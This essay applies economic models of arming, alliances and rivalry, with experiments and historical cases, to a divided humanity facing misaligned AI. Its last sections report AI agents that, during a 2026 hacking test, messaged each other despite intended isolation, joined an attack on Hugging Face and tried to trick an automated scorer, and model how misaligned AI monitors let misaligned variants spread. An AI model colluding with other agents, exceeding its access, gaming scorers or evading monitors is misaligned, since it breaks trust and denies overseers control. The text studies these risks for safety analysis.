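How security affects peace depends on what war destroys. If war destroys only insecure output, the condition for peace becomes r ≥ 1 − d, where d is the fraction of that output destroyed. γ drops out because greater security reduces what a party could seize and what it would risk in the same proportion. Peace then requires war to destroy at least half of what the parties fight over, even if they fight over very little.

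Both parties may prefer peace to war and still fail to keep it. With total resources of 100 divided 80 to 20, d = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the poorer party would get 20 in peace and 16.4 in a war for which both had armed. But it would get 22.4 from a surprise attack, so the richer party cannot safely stay unarmed.

A gift can solve this problem. If the richer party hands over 8.6 units, peace becomes just as good as war for the poorer one. The richer party keeps 71.4 units, more than the 59.6 it could expect from war. Such a gift remains worthwhile, by Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formulas, until the richer party starts with about 96 of the 100 units. A gift cannot help if even equally rich parties would attack each other.

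In the model, one gun can conquer a country and still cause as much destruction as a full war, which is odd. Garfinkel and Syropoulos answer this objection by giving each party some guns left over from the past, and report that the thresholds change but the main results do not. Another difficulty is that war is always an equilibrium too, because a party that expects an attack will arm and fight. The parties have to communicate to reach the peaceful outcome.

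Few states are unarmed. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count in which 26 of 196 countries, including Costa Rica and Iceland, have no army of their own. Seven of the 26 have a defence or friendship treaty with a protector, an arrangement that the two-party model leaves out.

Equal resources can make an armed peace unstable. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022), in *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, study two countries that dispute a resource over two periods. When war is only moderately destructive and the gains from trade are small, an armed peace is stable only if resources are sufficiently uneven. Equal rivals arm more heavily in total, so each would save more by eliminating the other. With uneven resources, the smaller country cannot arm enough to gain much from war, and the larger one gives up little by keeping the peace.

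### What trade does to arming

War usually interrupts trade, so partners who trade have more to lose from fighting. In the 2022 model, large enough gains from trade can make peace stable even if war destroys nothing. They can also make peace possible without arms when the countries have similar resources. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable without any gains from trade, but the partners may still need arms to maintain it.

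Trade can also change how much rivals arm when there is no prospect of open war. In *Arming in the global economy*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020) examine countries that use arms to divide a disputed resource, such as oil or land, which they need to produce goods. If the rivals trade with each other, a country that takes more of the resource leaves its rival with less to produce. The rival's exports become scarcer and more expensive, so the country pays more for its imports and gains less from arming.

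The effect reverses if two rivals sell the same good to a friendly third country. Arming then becomes more attractive because each rival can take some of the resource, reducing its competitor's output and getting a better price for its own.

Suppose two identical rivals dispute a resource worth 100 and can turn any resource into guns or goods one for one. Without trade, each spends 25 on arms. If they trade with each other, spend half their income on imports, and change their relative purchases by 2 per cent when relative prices change by 1 per cent, Garfinkel and colleagues' equations imply that each spends 17 on arms. If they trade with the third country instead, under the same assumptions, each spends 29. The extra arming can leave both rivals worse off than without trade.

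In this model, trade between rivals lowers their combined arming unless their goods are perfect substitutes, in which case neither country depends on what the other makes. Even when combined arming falls, one country may arm more if their resources are very different. Trade can also increase arming when it comes before the dispute. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a related model in which trade raises both countries' incomes, and the countries spend some of the extra income on arms for a possible conflict.

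Garfinkel and colleagues tested the theory with data on 67 countries from 1986 to 1999. Among countries with rivals, military spending tended to be higher when trade with those rivals was more costly, and lower when trade with friends was more costly. Both patterns fit the theory, but they weakened in the strictest test, which compared each country only with itself over time. In that test, the result for rivals was only marginally significant, and the result for friends was no longer significant.

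Partners inside one country may trade only with the outside world and not with each other. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2015 model, two groups contest land that produces oil, and a higher world price of oil leads both to arm more, whether they fight or settle. Openness to trade is most likely to support a settlement when the ordinary gains from trade are largest. In other cases it can lead to open conflict.

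### What commitment would have to do

If the partners could sign a binding agreement not to arm against each other, rivalry spending would fall to zero. The models suggest what could replace such an agreement and how much of that spending the replacement could remove.

If partners can see each other arming, they do not need to keep arms as a precaution against surprise attack. In the example with resources of 80 and 20, the poorer party could get 22.4 by attacking an unarmed partner, but only 16.4 if the partner saw the preparations and armed in time. Peace gives it 20, so it would no longer attack. The poorer party would need only 7 per cent of total resources for peace to hold, instead of 29. Garfinkel and Syropoulos attribute a similar difference in a model by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón to timing, because the parties in that model choose between war and peace before they arm, so neither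 can catch the other unarmed.

Partners who hold arms for leverage don't give them up just because each can observe what the other has. The partners who each spent 44 units to improve their terms could see each other's guns clearly, and the guns gave them leverage because the other side took them into account. A common enemy also makes arms harder to verify. Partners whose weapons can be used against either the enemy or each other can't simply disarm and let inspectors confirm it, so inspectors would have to check whether forces stood where they could threaten a partner.

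Partners do not need arms to deter an attack if the attacker would lose at least as much as it gained. Two equal partners with 100 units each and all output insecure would get 100 each from an unarmed peace, but either could get 160 by surprising the other if war destroyed 20 per cent of output. A penalty of 60 would cancel the gain. An eliminated partner cannot impose it, so it would have to come from someone who survived the attack or from something the attacker had already put at risk. A more destructive war can also remove the gain from attacking, and it reduces the leverage that arms provide. If the share of output destroyed by war, d, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first example, arms under the equal-savings rule fall from 44 to 33 per cent of resources. A penalty for attacking would not remove the arms held for leverage unless it also applied to arming, which the partners would have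 to be able to observe.

Partners will give up the arms they hold for leverage only if their shares do not change when their relative power does. By Münster's formula, if a fixed rule settles nine tenths of the division, two partners' spending on arms falls from 50 to 9 per cent of their resources. Rules for sharing the spoils of a joint victory must also be fixed. If the partners expect to renegotiate them once the enemy is gone, they will arm now for that negotiation, and the rules will do little to reduce their arms.

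A durable division also gives partners less reason to eliminate each other, because it lowers what they will spend on arms in the future. In the endless dispute over a prize of 100, partners who each spent 15 on arms per period would fight if ρ was above 0.4. If a lasting rule let them cut this to 5 each, they would fight only if ρ was above 2/3.

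## Do people and states behave as the models predict?

In the models, each party cares only about what it ends up with and correctly predicts what the others will do. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way in a laboratory, where they set the prize and the rules and can count every unit of effort. *Brothers in Arms* describes an experiment that Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath ran with 240 students in Munich in 2010. The students played out the model in which two allies face one opponent.

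In each round, the three players competed for a prize of 450 tokens, and each could spend up to 250. A side's chance of winning equalled its share of all spending, so decisiveness was 1. A wheel on the screen showed the two sides' shares as segments, and a spinning arrow picked the winner. The students kept their roles for 12 rounds, but the computer changed their partners and opponents at random so that nobody could build a reputation.

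In one version, allies who won split the prize equally. In another, they fought each other for the whole prize under the same rules. The table gives the average efforts that the study's estimates imply for the last six rounds, when the students had some experience.

| After a victory | Allies' joint effort, predicted | Observed | Opponent's effort, predicted | Observed | Alliance's chance, predicted | At observed efforts |
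|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 148 | 100 | 137 | 33% | 52% |
| Fight over the prize | 18 | 134 | 72 | 165 | 20% | 45% |

Everyone spent more than predicted, the allies by far the most. When the allies would have to fight each other for the prize, they spent more than seven times the predicted amount, while their opponent spent a little over twice as much as predicted. This nearly removed the handicap that the theory predicts for alliances. At these average efforts, an ally in that position could expect to lose about 43 tokens per round, compared with a predicted gain of 13.5.

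### Did the coming fight discourage the allies?

The allies' joint effort was only 14 tokens lower when they expected to fight each other, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ke, Konrad and Morath concluded in 2010 that the prospect of a fight did not discourage allies.

The test was fairly imprecise. The theory predicts that each ally will spend 16 tokens less if a fight will follow. The estimated drop was about 7 tokens, plus or minus roughly 19, so the data are consistent with both the predicted drop and no drop. They do rule out the predicted proportional drop of 64 per cent, which would have required allies who overspent this much to cut their effort by about 47 tokens each.

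The article the three economists eventually published under the same title, in 2013, reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), the allies together supplied only half as much effort as the single player even when they would share the prize peacefully, and less still when they expected to fight over it. The theory predicts a ratio of exactly one half for an equal split. The published result deserves more weight because a later experiment by the same team supports it, but the finding changed too much between versions to be a firm basis for estimating the size of the effect.

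In both versions, fighting side by side did not make allies gentler with each other afterwards. For comparison, the experimenters had pairs of strangers fight over 450 tokens without any earlier contest. In the 2010 data, former allies spent about 172 tokens each and strangers about 180, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The theory predicts 112.5 for both. In the published version, former allies fought harder than strangers.

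The students' own accounts were friendlier. In a questionnaire at the end of the 2010 sessions, 38 per cent of former allies said they had tried to keep efforts low for both players' sake, compared with 17 per cent of strangers. Perhaps some did hold back, but others offset this by spending more, out of anger or to recover what they had spent on the first contest. In the early rounds, players spent more against a partner who had fought hard against the opponent. They seem to have taken this effort as a warning of how the partner would behave later, rather than feeling grateful for it.

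### What happens when allies can choose peace?

Allies usually have some choice about whether to fight over the spoils. The same economists gave 282 students this choice in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*. The prize was again 450 tokens, and there were 24 rounds. After a victory, each ally chose between a peaceful split and a fight for everything. If both chose to split, they divided the prize. If only one chose to split, a fight followed nine times out of ten.

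A player interested only in money should never choose to fight. In equilibrium, fighting leaves each ally with 112.5 tokens on average, compared with 225 from an equal split. In one version, the peaceful split gave 70 per cent of the prize to one ally and 30 per cent to the other, with the shares assigned at random after the victory. Even the smaller share, 135 tokens, is more than the average from fighting.

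In two further versions, the allies had to state before the contest with the opponent whether they intended to split or fight. These statements were private in one version and visible to all the players in the other. They were not binding, so the public ones resembled an unenforceable non-aggression pact.

| Version | Players who chose to fight | Victorious alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 14% | 24% |
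| 70–30 split | 33% | 55% |
| Equal split, private statements | 17% | 28% |
| Equal split, public statements | 14% | 25% |

About a quarter of victorious alliances broke up even though they could have divided the prize equally at no cost. One ally can start a fight alone, so a small minority of aggressive players can do a lot of damage. Former allies spent 165 tokens each on fighting, which left the average player with 60 tokens from the prize. Many players who were offered 135 tokens chose to fight anyway, apparently because they minded getting less than half of what their partner got.

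This is a problem for the argument that a fixed rule of division removes the need for arms. In Münster's formula, the effect of a rule depends on how much of the output it covers, and any rule works as long as it holds. Here the rule covered the entire prize, but either partner could overturn it, and partners overturned an unequal rule more than twice as often as an equal one.

When statements were public, 89 per cent of allies said they would split, but alliances did not fight significantly less often than when nobody had said anything. Among players who did not do what they had announced, most in the public version had promised peace and then chose to fight, while most in the private version had announced a fight and then chose peace. Some players evidently used the public promise to keep their partner's effort up.

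Allies had a reason to promise peace. Those who saw their partner announce a fight spent about 31 tokens less against the common opponent. A promise of peace was therefore useful before the victory, while the alliance still needed both members, but not afterward. However, partners never knowingly met again, so breaking a promise had no consequences in later rounds. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades may be more careful about breaking promises.

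The more an ally had spent against the opponent compared with its partner, the more likely it was to start a fight over the prize. A gap of 50 tokens raised the probability by about 5 percentage points. Once a fight had started, a gap in either direction made it more intense. The models of successive contests predict no such effect. Real partners may remember who bore more of the burden. If they do, free-riding weakens the alliance's effort against the enemy and also makes a later break more likely.

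### Does the theory get the proportions right?

The unequal split also provides a better test of whether rivalry weakens the common effort. Before the victory, each ally could expect half of the prize on average under either split, and only the likelihood of a fight between the allies differed. Each ally spent about 54 tokens against the opponent when the peaceful split was equal, and about 17 fewer when it was unequal.

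To compare this drop with the theory, suppose the allies correctly expected the fights that took place, at a cost of 165 tokens each. Winning was worth about 185 tokens to each ally with the equal split and 135 with the unequal one. For these stakes, the formula for two allies against one opponent gives joint efforts of 38 and 24 tokens respectively, a drop of 37 per cent. The observed drop was about 32 per cent. The theory's prediction of the proportional effect of rivalry is therefore close to the observed effect, but the allies spent about three times as much as it predicts in both versions.

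The same thing happens in an experiment that Bhattacharya and Rampal report in *Contests Within and Between Groups*. They reversed the order of the two contests, so group members fought over how to divide the spoils before they knew whether there would be any. They compare this to an American election, where candidates fight each other in the primaries and their supporters then have to unite against the other party.

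The 152 subjects were students at Ohio State University. Each group had two factions of two people. The factions first competed for the better reward, and then the whole group competed with another group. If the group won, each member of the winning faction got 990 units of experimental money and each member of the losing faction got 330. Losing groups got nothing. The cost of a contribution rose with its square, so 50 tokens cost 25 units and 100 tokens cost 100.

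In some sessions the two groups were evenly matched, while in others every token that one group spent in the contest between groups counted double. The theory predicts that this advantage should not change how much the two groups spend against each other. But it should make the factions of the stronger group fight each other harder, because a larger share of the spoils is worth more to people who are likely to win them.

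For these rewards, the model predicts contributions to the contest between factions of 50 tokens per person in the stronger group and 34 in the weaker one. The subjects contributed 74 and 50, almost 50% more than predicted in each group, but the ratio between their contributions, 1.47, was almost exactly the predicted 1.48. In evenly matched groups, they contributed about 55 tokens, compared with a prediction of 42.

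Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the group cohesion effect, and its results partly support it. Members of the disadvantaged group fought each other less than members of the advantaged group. But nearly all of this difference arose because members of the advantaged group fought each other more than members of evenly matched groups did. Being at a disadvantage reduced internal rivalry by only about 8 per cent, compared with a predicted 20. The comparison is also rough, because there were only three sessions of one kind and five of the other.

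The results of the contest between groups were somewhat more encouraging for alliances, because losing an internal fight did not make people withdraw from the common effort. If their group won, the winners of the internal contest would receive 990 units and the losers 330, so the theory predicts that winners will contribute three times as much as losers. Winners did contribute more, but losers carried a larger share of the effort than predicted. The losers knew, though, that they would still benefit from a common victory. A faction that expected its partners to take everything might behave differently.

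### Does enforcement inside a group help?

Groups that can punish slackers should suffer less from free-riding. In experiments where people contribute to a common project, the ability to punish usually leaves the group better off. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) let group members punish each other during a contest between groups.

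The theory predicts that neither group size nor the possibility of punishment will affect total spending. In the experiment, however, individuals spent more than predicted, groups spent much more than individuals, and punishment raised the groups' spending further. The working paper *Inter-group conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (2007) reports that the groups' material losses towards the end of the experiment were 257 per cent of the predicted level without punishment and 869 per cent with it. Members also contributed more equally when they could punish each other.

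Discipline stopped members from contributing too little, but each group's extra effort cancelled the other's. A group facing an enemy it did not choose may well want this discipline, since it cannot stop the contest by holding back. Still, the result shows that contributions do not settle at the level best for the group, and that members may press one another to contribute well above it.

Groups sometimes spend less than individuals. *Brothers in Arms* cites an experiment by Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang in which single players and teams whose members could talk to each other both spent more than predicted, but the teams spent somewhat less than the single players. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, found that players who had chosen to ally coped better with free-riding than players forced together by the rules. People who planned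 to spend more than average preferred to stand alone. When they had to join an alliance, they spent even more and their partners spent less. A common enemy that attacks everyone forces such people into the same alliance, so the results for imposed alliances are more relevant here.

### What the excess effort means for the formulas

Participants in the Munich experiments kept overspending even as they gained experience. Whether they were strangers or former allies, they spent about 25 tokens more fighting each other in the second half of the 2010 sessions than in the first. In Bhattacharya and Rampal's experiment, however, contributions declined over time.

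One explanation is that people enjoy winning. But if the pleasure of winning were worth a fixed amount, it should matter less when the prize is large. Ke, Konrad and Morath doubled the prize to 900 tokens in a further version of their first experiment, and spending roughly doubled too. To explain this, the pleasure of winning would have to grow in proportion to the prize. The limit on spending had also doubled, from 250 to 500, so some students may have chosen a familiar fraction of the limit.

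People may also want to finish ahead of their rivals, according to an evolutionary argument in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*. In a contest for a prize of 450 tokens, two players who cared only about their own payoffs would each spend 112.5 tokens, while two who cared only about the difference between their payoffs would each spend 225, together using up the prize's full value. The strangers in the 2010 experiment spent 180, which is between these two amounts. This explanation would apply to states better than a taste for gambling with tokens, because a government that fears its neighbours has good reason to care about relative strength.

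One can account for this excess by raising the product aγ until the formulas' prediction fits. Two strangers spent 80 per cent of the prize against each other rather than the predicted 50, which corresponds to an aγ of 1.6 rather than 1. If the same correction applied to partners who divide their resources between production and arms, two partners whose entire output is insecure would put 62 per cent into arms rather than 50. Five partners with a tenth of their output insecure would put in 39 per cent rather than 29.

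That correction is only a rough guide to how far the formulas might err. The subjects competed for a fixed prize with money they could not have used to produce anything, so they did not have to choose between arming and producing. Nobody had a partly secure share either, and people may not overspend by the same proportion when only a tenth of what they own is in dispute. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of 14 euros in the 2010 experiment. The experiments support the formulas best on comparisons, such as how much effort falls when a fight becomes more likely, and least on levels, where there is usually more conflict than the formulas predict.

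### Greece and Turkey inside NATO

Nobody records which of a state's arms are meant for use against a partner, but Greece and Turkey have made this clearer than most allies. They joined NATO together in 1952, and both bordered the Soviet bloc. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there that Greece's military government had backed. Greece then withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated command for six years. In 1975 Turkey created an army on its Aegean coast, opposite the Greek islands, and did not assign it to NATO. By the mid-1980s the Greek government had officially named Turkey as its main threat.

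Through most of the 1980s, Greece spent roughly 5 to 6 per cent of its GDP on defence and Turkey roughly 3 to 5. These ranges cover both yearly changes and later revisions of GDP. The average for NATO's European members was a little over 3 per cent. If Greece would have spent the average without its quarrel with Turkey, the quarrel accounted for a third to a half of its military budget, or about 2 to 3 per cent of GDP.

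The average may be the wrong comparison. The estimate could be too high, because Greece's border with communist Bulgaria gave it more reason to arm than Belgium or Portugal had. It could also be too low, because a small country protected by an American guarantee might have spent less than the average if it had felt safe from its allied neighbour.

Economists have tried to get around this by studying how the budgets moved over time. In its simplest form, the method estimates an equation such as

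m_G = c + r·m_T + s·m_W

Here m_G is Greek military spending, m_T is Turkish spending and m_W is spending by the Warsaw Pact. The coefficient r measures how strongly Greece reacted to Turkish spending, and s measures how strongly it reacted to Warsaw Pact spending. A second equation does the same for Turkey.

Studies disagree on whether Greece and Turkey reacted to each other's military spending. Some find that both did, some find that only Greece did, and others find no stable reaction. There are only a few decades of annual figures, and the results change with the period and with whether the economist measures spending as a share of GDP or as an amount of money. The two budgets can also rise together for reasons unrelated to an arms race, such as economic growth or American aid. For many years the US Congress kept military aid at about seven dollars for Greece to every ten for Turkey, which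 by itself would make their arms move together.

Two partners may still be rivals even if their military budgets don't react to each other. In the equilibrium of a guns-versus-butter model, both can spend a large and constant share of their resources on arming against each other, so neither side changes anything for the other to react to.

Most of these arms were what Niou and Zeigler call dual-use weapons. Greek and Turkish tanks and aircraft added to NATO's strength but could also be used against each other, although forces on the Aegean islands and the coast facing them were of little use to the alliance. Greece, the smaller of the two, carried the heavier burden, as Niou and Zeigler's model predicts if partners distrust each other enough. Models in which allies fight over joint spoils after defeating their enemy do not apply, because Greece and Turkey were already rivals during the contest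 with the Soviet bloc, and their dispute was over the waters of the Aegean and the status of Cyprus.

Greece and Turkey's dispute continued after the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union was no longer their common enemy. Most of NATO's European members sharply cut defence spending as a share of GDP in the 1990s, but Greece and Turkey remained near the top by that measure. This suggests that a good part of their spending had never been about the Soviet Union. The inference is weak for Turkey, which was also fighting Kurdish insurgents at home in those years. Spending during and after the Cold War cannot show how much each country would have spent if it had trusted the other.

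### Nationalists and Communists during the war with Japan

In China, one can count soldiers instead of money. Under the truce of 1937, the Communist forces nominally joined the national army as the Eighth Route Army and the New Fourth Army but kept their own commanders. Estimates of the number of government troops in the cordon around the main Communist area range from about 200,000 to 500,000, and Ballantine's figure is near the upper end.

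The size of the government's army is also uncertain, which makes it hard to say what share of it this was. On paper the army had between three and six million men, depending on the year and which units are counted, and many units were far below strength. Ballantine's 400,000 would be between 7 and 13 per cent of the total. The extremes of both ranges give 3 to 17 per cent.

A headcount probably understates how much fighting strength the cordon tied up, since some of the government's best divisions were in it and most of the rest of the army was badly equipped. It also leaves out the Communist troops on the other side of the line. But some of the soldiers in the cordon were there at least partly because of Japan. The same command had to hold the passes and river crossings that protected the north-west, and in 1944 it sent some of its troops east to meet a Japanese offensive.

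The Communists' own division of effort is harder to establish. Nationalist sources claimed that Mao Zedong had told the Communists to devote 70 per cent of their effort to expansion, 20 per cent to dealing with the Nationalists and 10 per cent to fighting Japan. Historians doubt that the instruction is authentic, and it is hard to reconcile with the Hundred Regiments Offensive of 1940, when the Communists committed a large part of their regular forces in northern China against Japanese railways and garrisons. Their forces did grow, from a few tens of thousands in 1937 to around half a million by 1940. But an army behind Japanese lines was useful against both Japan and the Nationalists, so its growth is weak evidence of which one the Communists meant to fight.

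By then the partners were also fighting each other. In October 1940 the Communist New Fourth Army defeated a larger government force in Jiangsu province. The government had ordered the Communists to move their troops north of the Yangtze, and in January 1941 its forces, usually put at about 80,000, surrounded the New Fourth Army's headquarters column of about 9,000 people in southern Anhui province. Around 2,000 escaped, and the rest died or were captured. Each side blamed the other. The government declared the New Fourth Army dissolved and cut off pay and supplies to the Communist forces, but neither side formally ended the alliance.

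The timing fits the group cohesion effect. The truce came when Japan was about to launch a full-scale invasion, and the worst clashes came after its advance had slowed at the end of 1938. But the Communists' growth in those years would have alarmed the government however hard Japan was pressing, so the war's changing intensity may not explain the timing.

The weapons were dual-use, though those in the cordon were in effect separate. The contests were partly simultaneous, since the two parties fought each other in 1940 and 1941 while still at war with Japan. They were also partly successive, since both parties expected to fight over who would govern China once Japan had lost, and full-scale civil war followed in 1946.

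In the closest model, allies lose the forces they send against the enemy and cannot replace them. It predicted that each of two allies as strong as their enemy would hold back 63 per cent of its forces. The share in the cordon was much smaller. Unlike the allies in the model, the parties could recruit. They also had more at stake than spoils, because Japan was occupying their territory and could have destroyed either of them.

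The size of the cordon also understates how much they held back, because units elsewhere avoided battle to preserve their strength. Their reasons can't be inferred from troop counts. A commander might have been saving his men for the civil war, leaving the fighting to the Americans after December 1941, or protecting soldiers who were too hungry and badly armed to attack. Rivalry and free-riding are different problems with different remedies in the models, but they would have looked the same to the Japanese.

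## Do these models fit a divided humanity facing a unified AI?

The Nationalists and Communists agreed on little, but both knew that Japan was a single state and that it was their enemy. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might not be a single opponent, and it might be hard to recognise as an enemy.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives one argument about how humans would fare against such an AI. It assumes that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources, and with AI that does what they want, can use an equivalent strategy to gain about as much influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games like tic-tac-toe cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and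 then use the same strategy.

Suppose the misaligned AI starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans are divided into 99 groups that each have as many resources as the AI and can copy what it does. All hundred players are in the same position, so each can expect to end up with 1 per cent of the influence, which leaves humans with 99 per cent. Christiano took this symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor, then listed ways the assumption could fail.

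### How rivalry could break the assumption

The symmetry argument is about shares of a fixed total, but in guns-versus-butter models the total shrinks as the players arm. If the hundred players fought over everything they had, Niou and Zeigler's formula implies they would spend 99 per cent of all resources on arms. Humans would still hold 99 per cent of what was left, but that would be only about 1 per cent of what the world started with.

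Rivalry among humans can also reduce their share of resources if the AI has no internal conflict. Suppose that both sides have the same technology and double whatever they invest in each round. The AI invests everything, but the humans use 20 per cent of their resources to arm against one another. If the humans start with 99 times as much as the AI, it overtakes them in the 21st round. If they use only 5 per cent on rivalry, it overtakes them in the 90th.

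*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to aligned AI. An AI that gives humans part of its resources grows more slowly than one that keeps everything for its own goal, so a single well-aligned AI is not enough to protect the human share. Humans could reduce this handicap by investing now and consuming later. They would find it harder to postpone spending on rivalry, because a faction that waits to arm is vulnerable to partners that arm now.

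Copying a strategy also requires a group that can act as one. An AI with half the world's resources under one command could buy up most of the supply of advanced chips. Ten governments with a twentieth of the resources each could do this only by agreement. Each government would also have AI aligned with its own interests, which could copy strategies for use against the other nine. The same AI might help governments find bargains they would have missed, and then better technology would reduce rivalry.

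When the essay appeared, critics also objected that people may care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does. Christiano accepted that this could give the AI a one-time advantage. Critics also argued that an AI that faithfully follows its users may repeat their mistakes. He replied that aligned AI should serve what people would want on reflection, including their wish to keep control of their resources.

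Some later work leaves out rivalry between humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a security dilemma between humans and an AI as a two-player game. Humanity is a single player, so it has no partners to arm against. If the AI would lose more from confrontation than it could gain, it has no incentive to resist being shut down. Otherwise it may strike first, and humans adjust their strategy to what they expect it to do.

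### Would the AI be one opponent?

Copies of a single AI model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training. If those weights give it a goal about the state of the world, every copy pursues the same outcome and has no preference about which copy achieves it. The copies would then have nothing to divide among themselves after a victory. They might also be able to examine each other's code, which would make their promises more credible than those of governments.

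Identical copies of an AI can still be rivals if each copy has a goal for itself, such as its own survival or its own score on a task. For example, two copies of a chess program play to beat each other. Users can also give copies of one model opposing instructions, and companies train different models that may end up with different goals.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) combines unity and rivalry in one model. AI lineages compete to replicate, while the members of a lineage may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so a single failure can hit them all. An AI that helps humans gives up some replication, and competing lineages share the benefits of its help. But its lineage may be more likely to survive a common failure, because humans can restore the systems that helped them. This protects humans only if they restore aligned AI and the lineages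 still depend on humans to restore them. Rival human factions could fail to restore aligned AI, since each might restore whichever system was most useful against the others.

Some evidence on how copies behave comes from July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

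Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which is the opposite of free-riding. Coordination was far from perfect and sometimes broke down into conflict. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* also mentions an agent that decided not to take part.

This is evidence that large numbers of AI agents can cooperate without instructions to do so, but the conditions were unusually favourable. About 95 per cent of the agents came from one model. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer, and a trick that one agent discovered could help all the others. In the alliance models, this would be a prize that every member could enjoy in full. The agents had no spoils to fight over, so the incident can't show how they would have divided any.

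The investigation covered a few days at one company. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the team did not investigate where the behaviour came from or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The second model involved was also OpenAI's, so the incident provides no evidence on whether AI systems from competing companies would collaborate.

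If AI systems turn out to be rivals of each other, they will have less effort left for a contest with humans. In Münster's model, when one side is already ahead, a weaker opponent makes external effort less rewarding to that side, and its members put part of the effort they save into competing with each other. A model that assumes a unified AI would then understate how much effort humans put into competing with each other. Each human faction might also side with a different AI, and then there would be no common enemy.

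### Which defences also work against partners?

In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same lead could help defend against a misaligned AI. Advanced AI is therefore dual-use in Niou and Zeigler's sense, and part of what a country spends on AI because it distrusts other countries also strengthens the common defence.

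Chips are dual-use when a country buys or makes them, but an export control on chips weakens the partner and adds nothing to anyone's defence against AI. A gun, by contrast, adds to an alliance's total strength whichever ally owns it. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

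China has responded by building its own chip industry. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s and was probably many years behind. A second supply chain is expensive, and part of the cost is rivalry spending, because China would need it less if the two countries trusted each other. The chips would still be useful against a common enemy.

Cyber defence is partly dual-use. A faction that finds a flaw in widely used software can help repair it everywhere, which protects all factions and threatens none. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it to attack a partner, but this leaves itself and everyone else exposed to an AI that finds the same flaw.

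Military AI may even have opposite effects in the two contests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who said that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. Faster decisions are an advantage against a human rival, but an army that relies on AI has already given up part of its defence if the AI is the enemy.

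AI is harder to inspect than tanks and aircraft, whose position partly shows whom they threaten. Nobody can tell from a data centre's location what the models inside are for. An inspector who could find out would probably also learn secrets worth stealing, so a partner has reason to refuse inspection. Without it, partners keep more arms as a precaution, which raises rivalry spending.

Distrust therefore takes less away from the common defence when weapons are dual-use than when they are separate, as in Münster's model. Export controls, secret software flaws and the difficulty of inspection make it take more away. The dual-use model leaves these out, because its allies can do nothing to each other before a collapse except arm.

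### What if the arms do not obey?

In Niou and Zeigler's model, a gun always serves whoever bought it. A faction that defends itself with AI cannot be sure its systems will serve it, because they may be misaligned or may cooperate with the enemy.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* has a simple condition for when misaligned AI spreads. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans a share xₐ of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

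σq < xₐ

The expected penalty must therefore be at least as large as what alignment costs the AI. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too. When a share z of the population is misaligned, the probability of detection falls to q₀(1 − z), and the population has a tipping point at

z = 1 − xₐ/(σq₀)

With xₐ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.8, misaligned variants die out if they start below a tipping point of 50 per cent and take over if they start above it. If rushed factions test their systems less carefully and q₀ drops to 0.5, the tipping point falls to 20 per cent. When q₀ is 0.4 or less, monitoring gives no protection.

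The Hugging Face investigation ran into this problem in practice. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but could not rule out that these agents had misled them. They also found that the agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining.

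Unreliable arms weaken the argument that fear makes an alliance stronger. In Niou and Zeigler's example with three equal players, allies buy extra arms when their alliance has an even chance of collapsing, which raises the enemy's chance of losing from 44 to 56 per cent. If a fifth of the allies' arms went over to the enemy, that chance would fall back to 44 per cent. Allies who trusted each other would run a similar risk with their smaller arsenals, but they could spend more time testing their arms.

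A faction that expected its AI to change sides would buy less of it, but perhaps only slightly less, because the faction would bear only part of the damage if its systems joined an enemy that threatens everyone. Factions would also need to spend more on monitoring and might want more protection against a partner's AI acting without orders. On balance, unreliability probably reduces the value of rivalry spending more than the amount.

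### Could the AI make separate deals?

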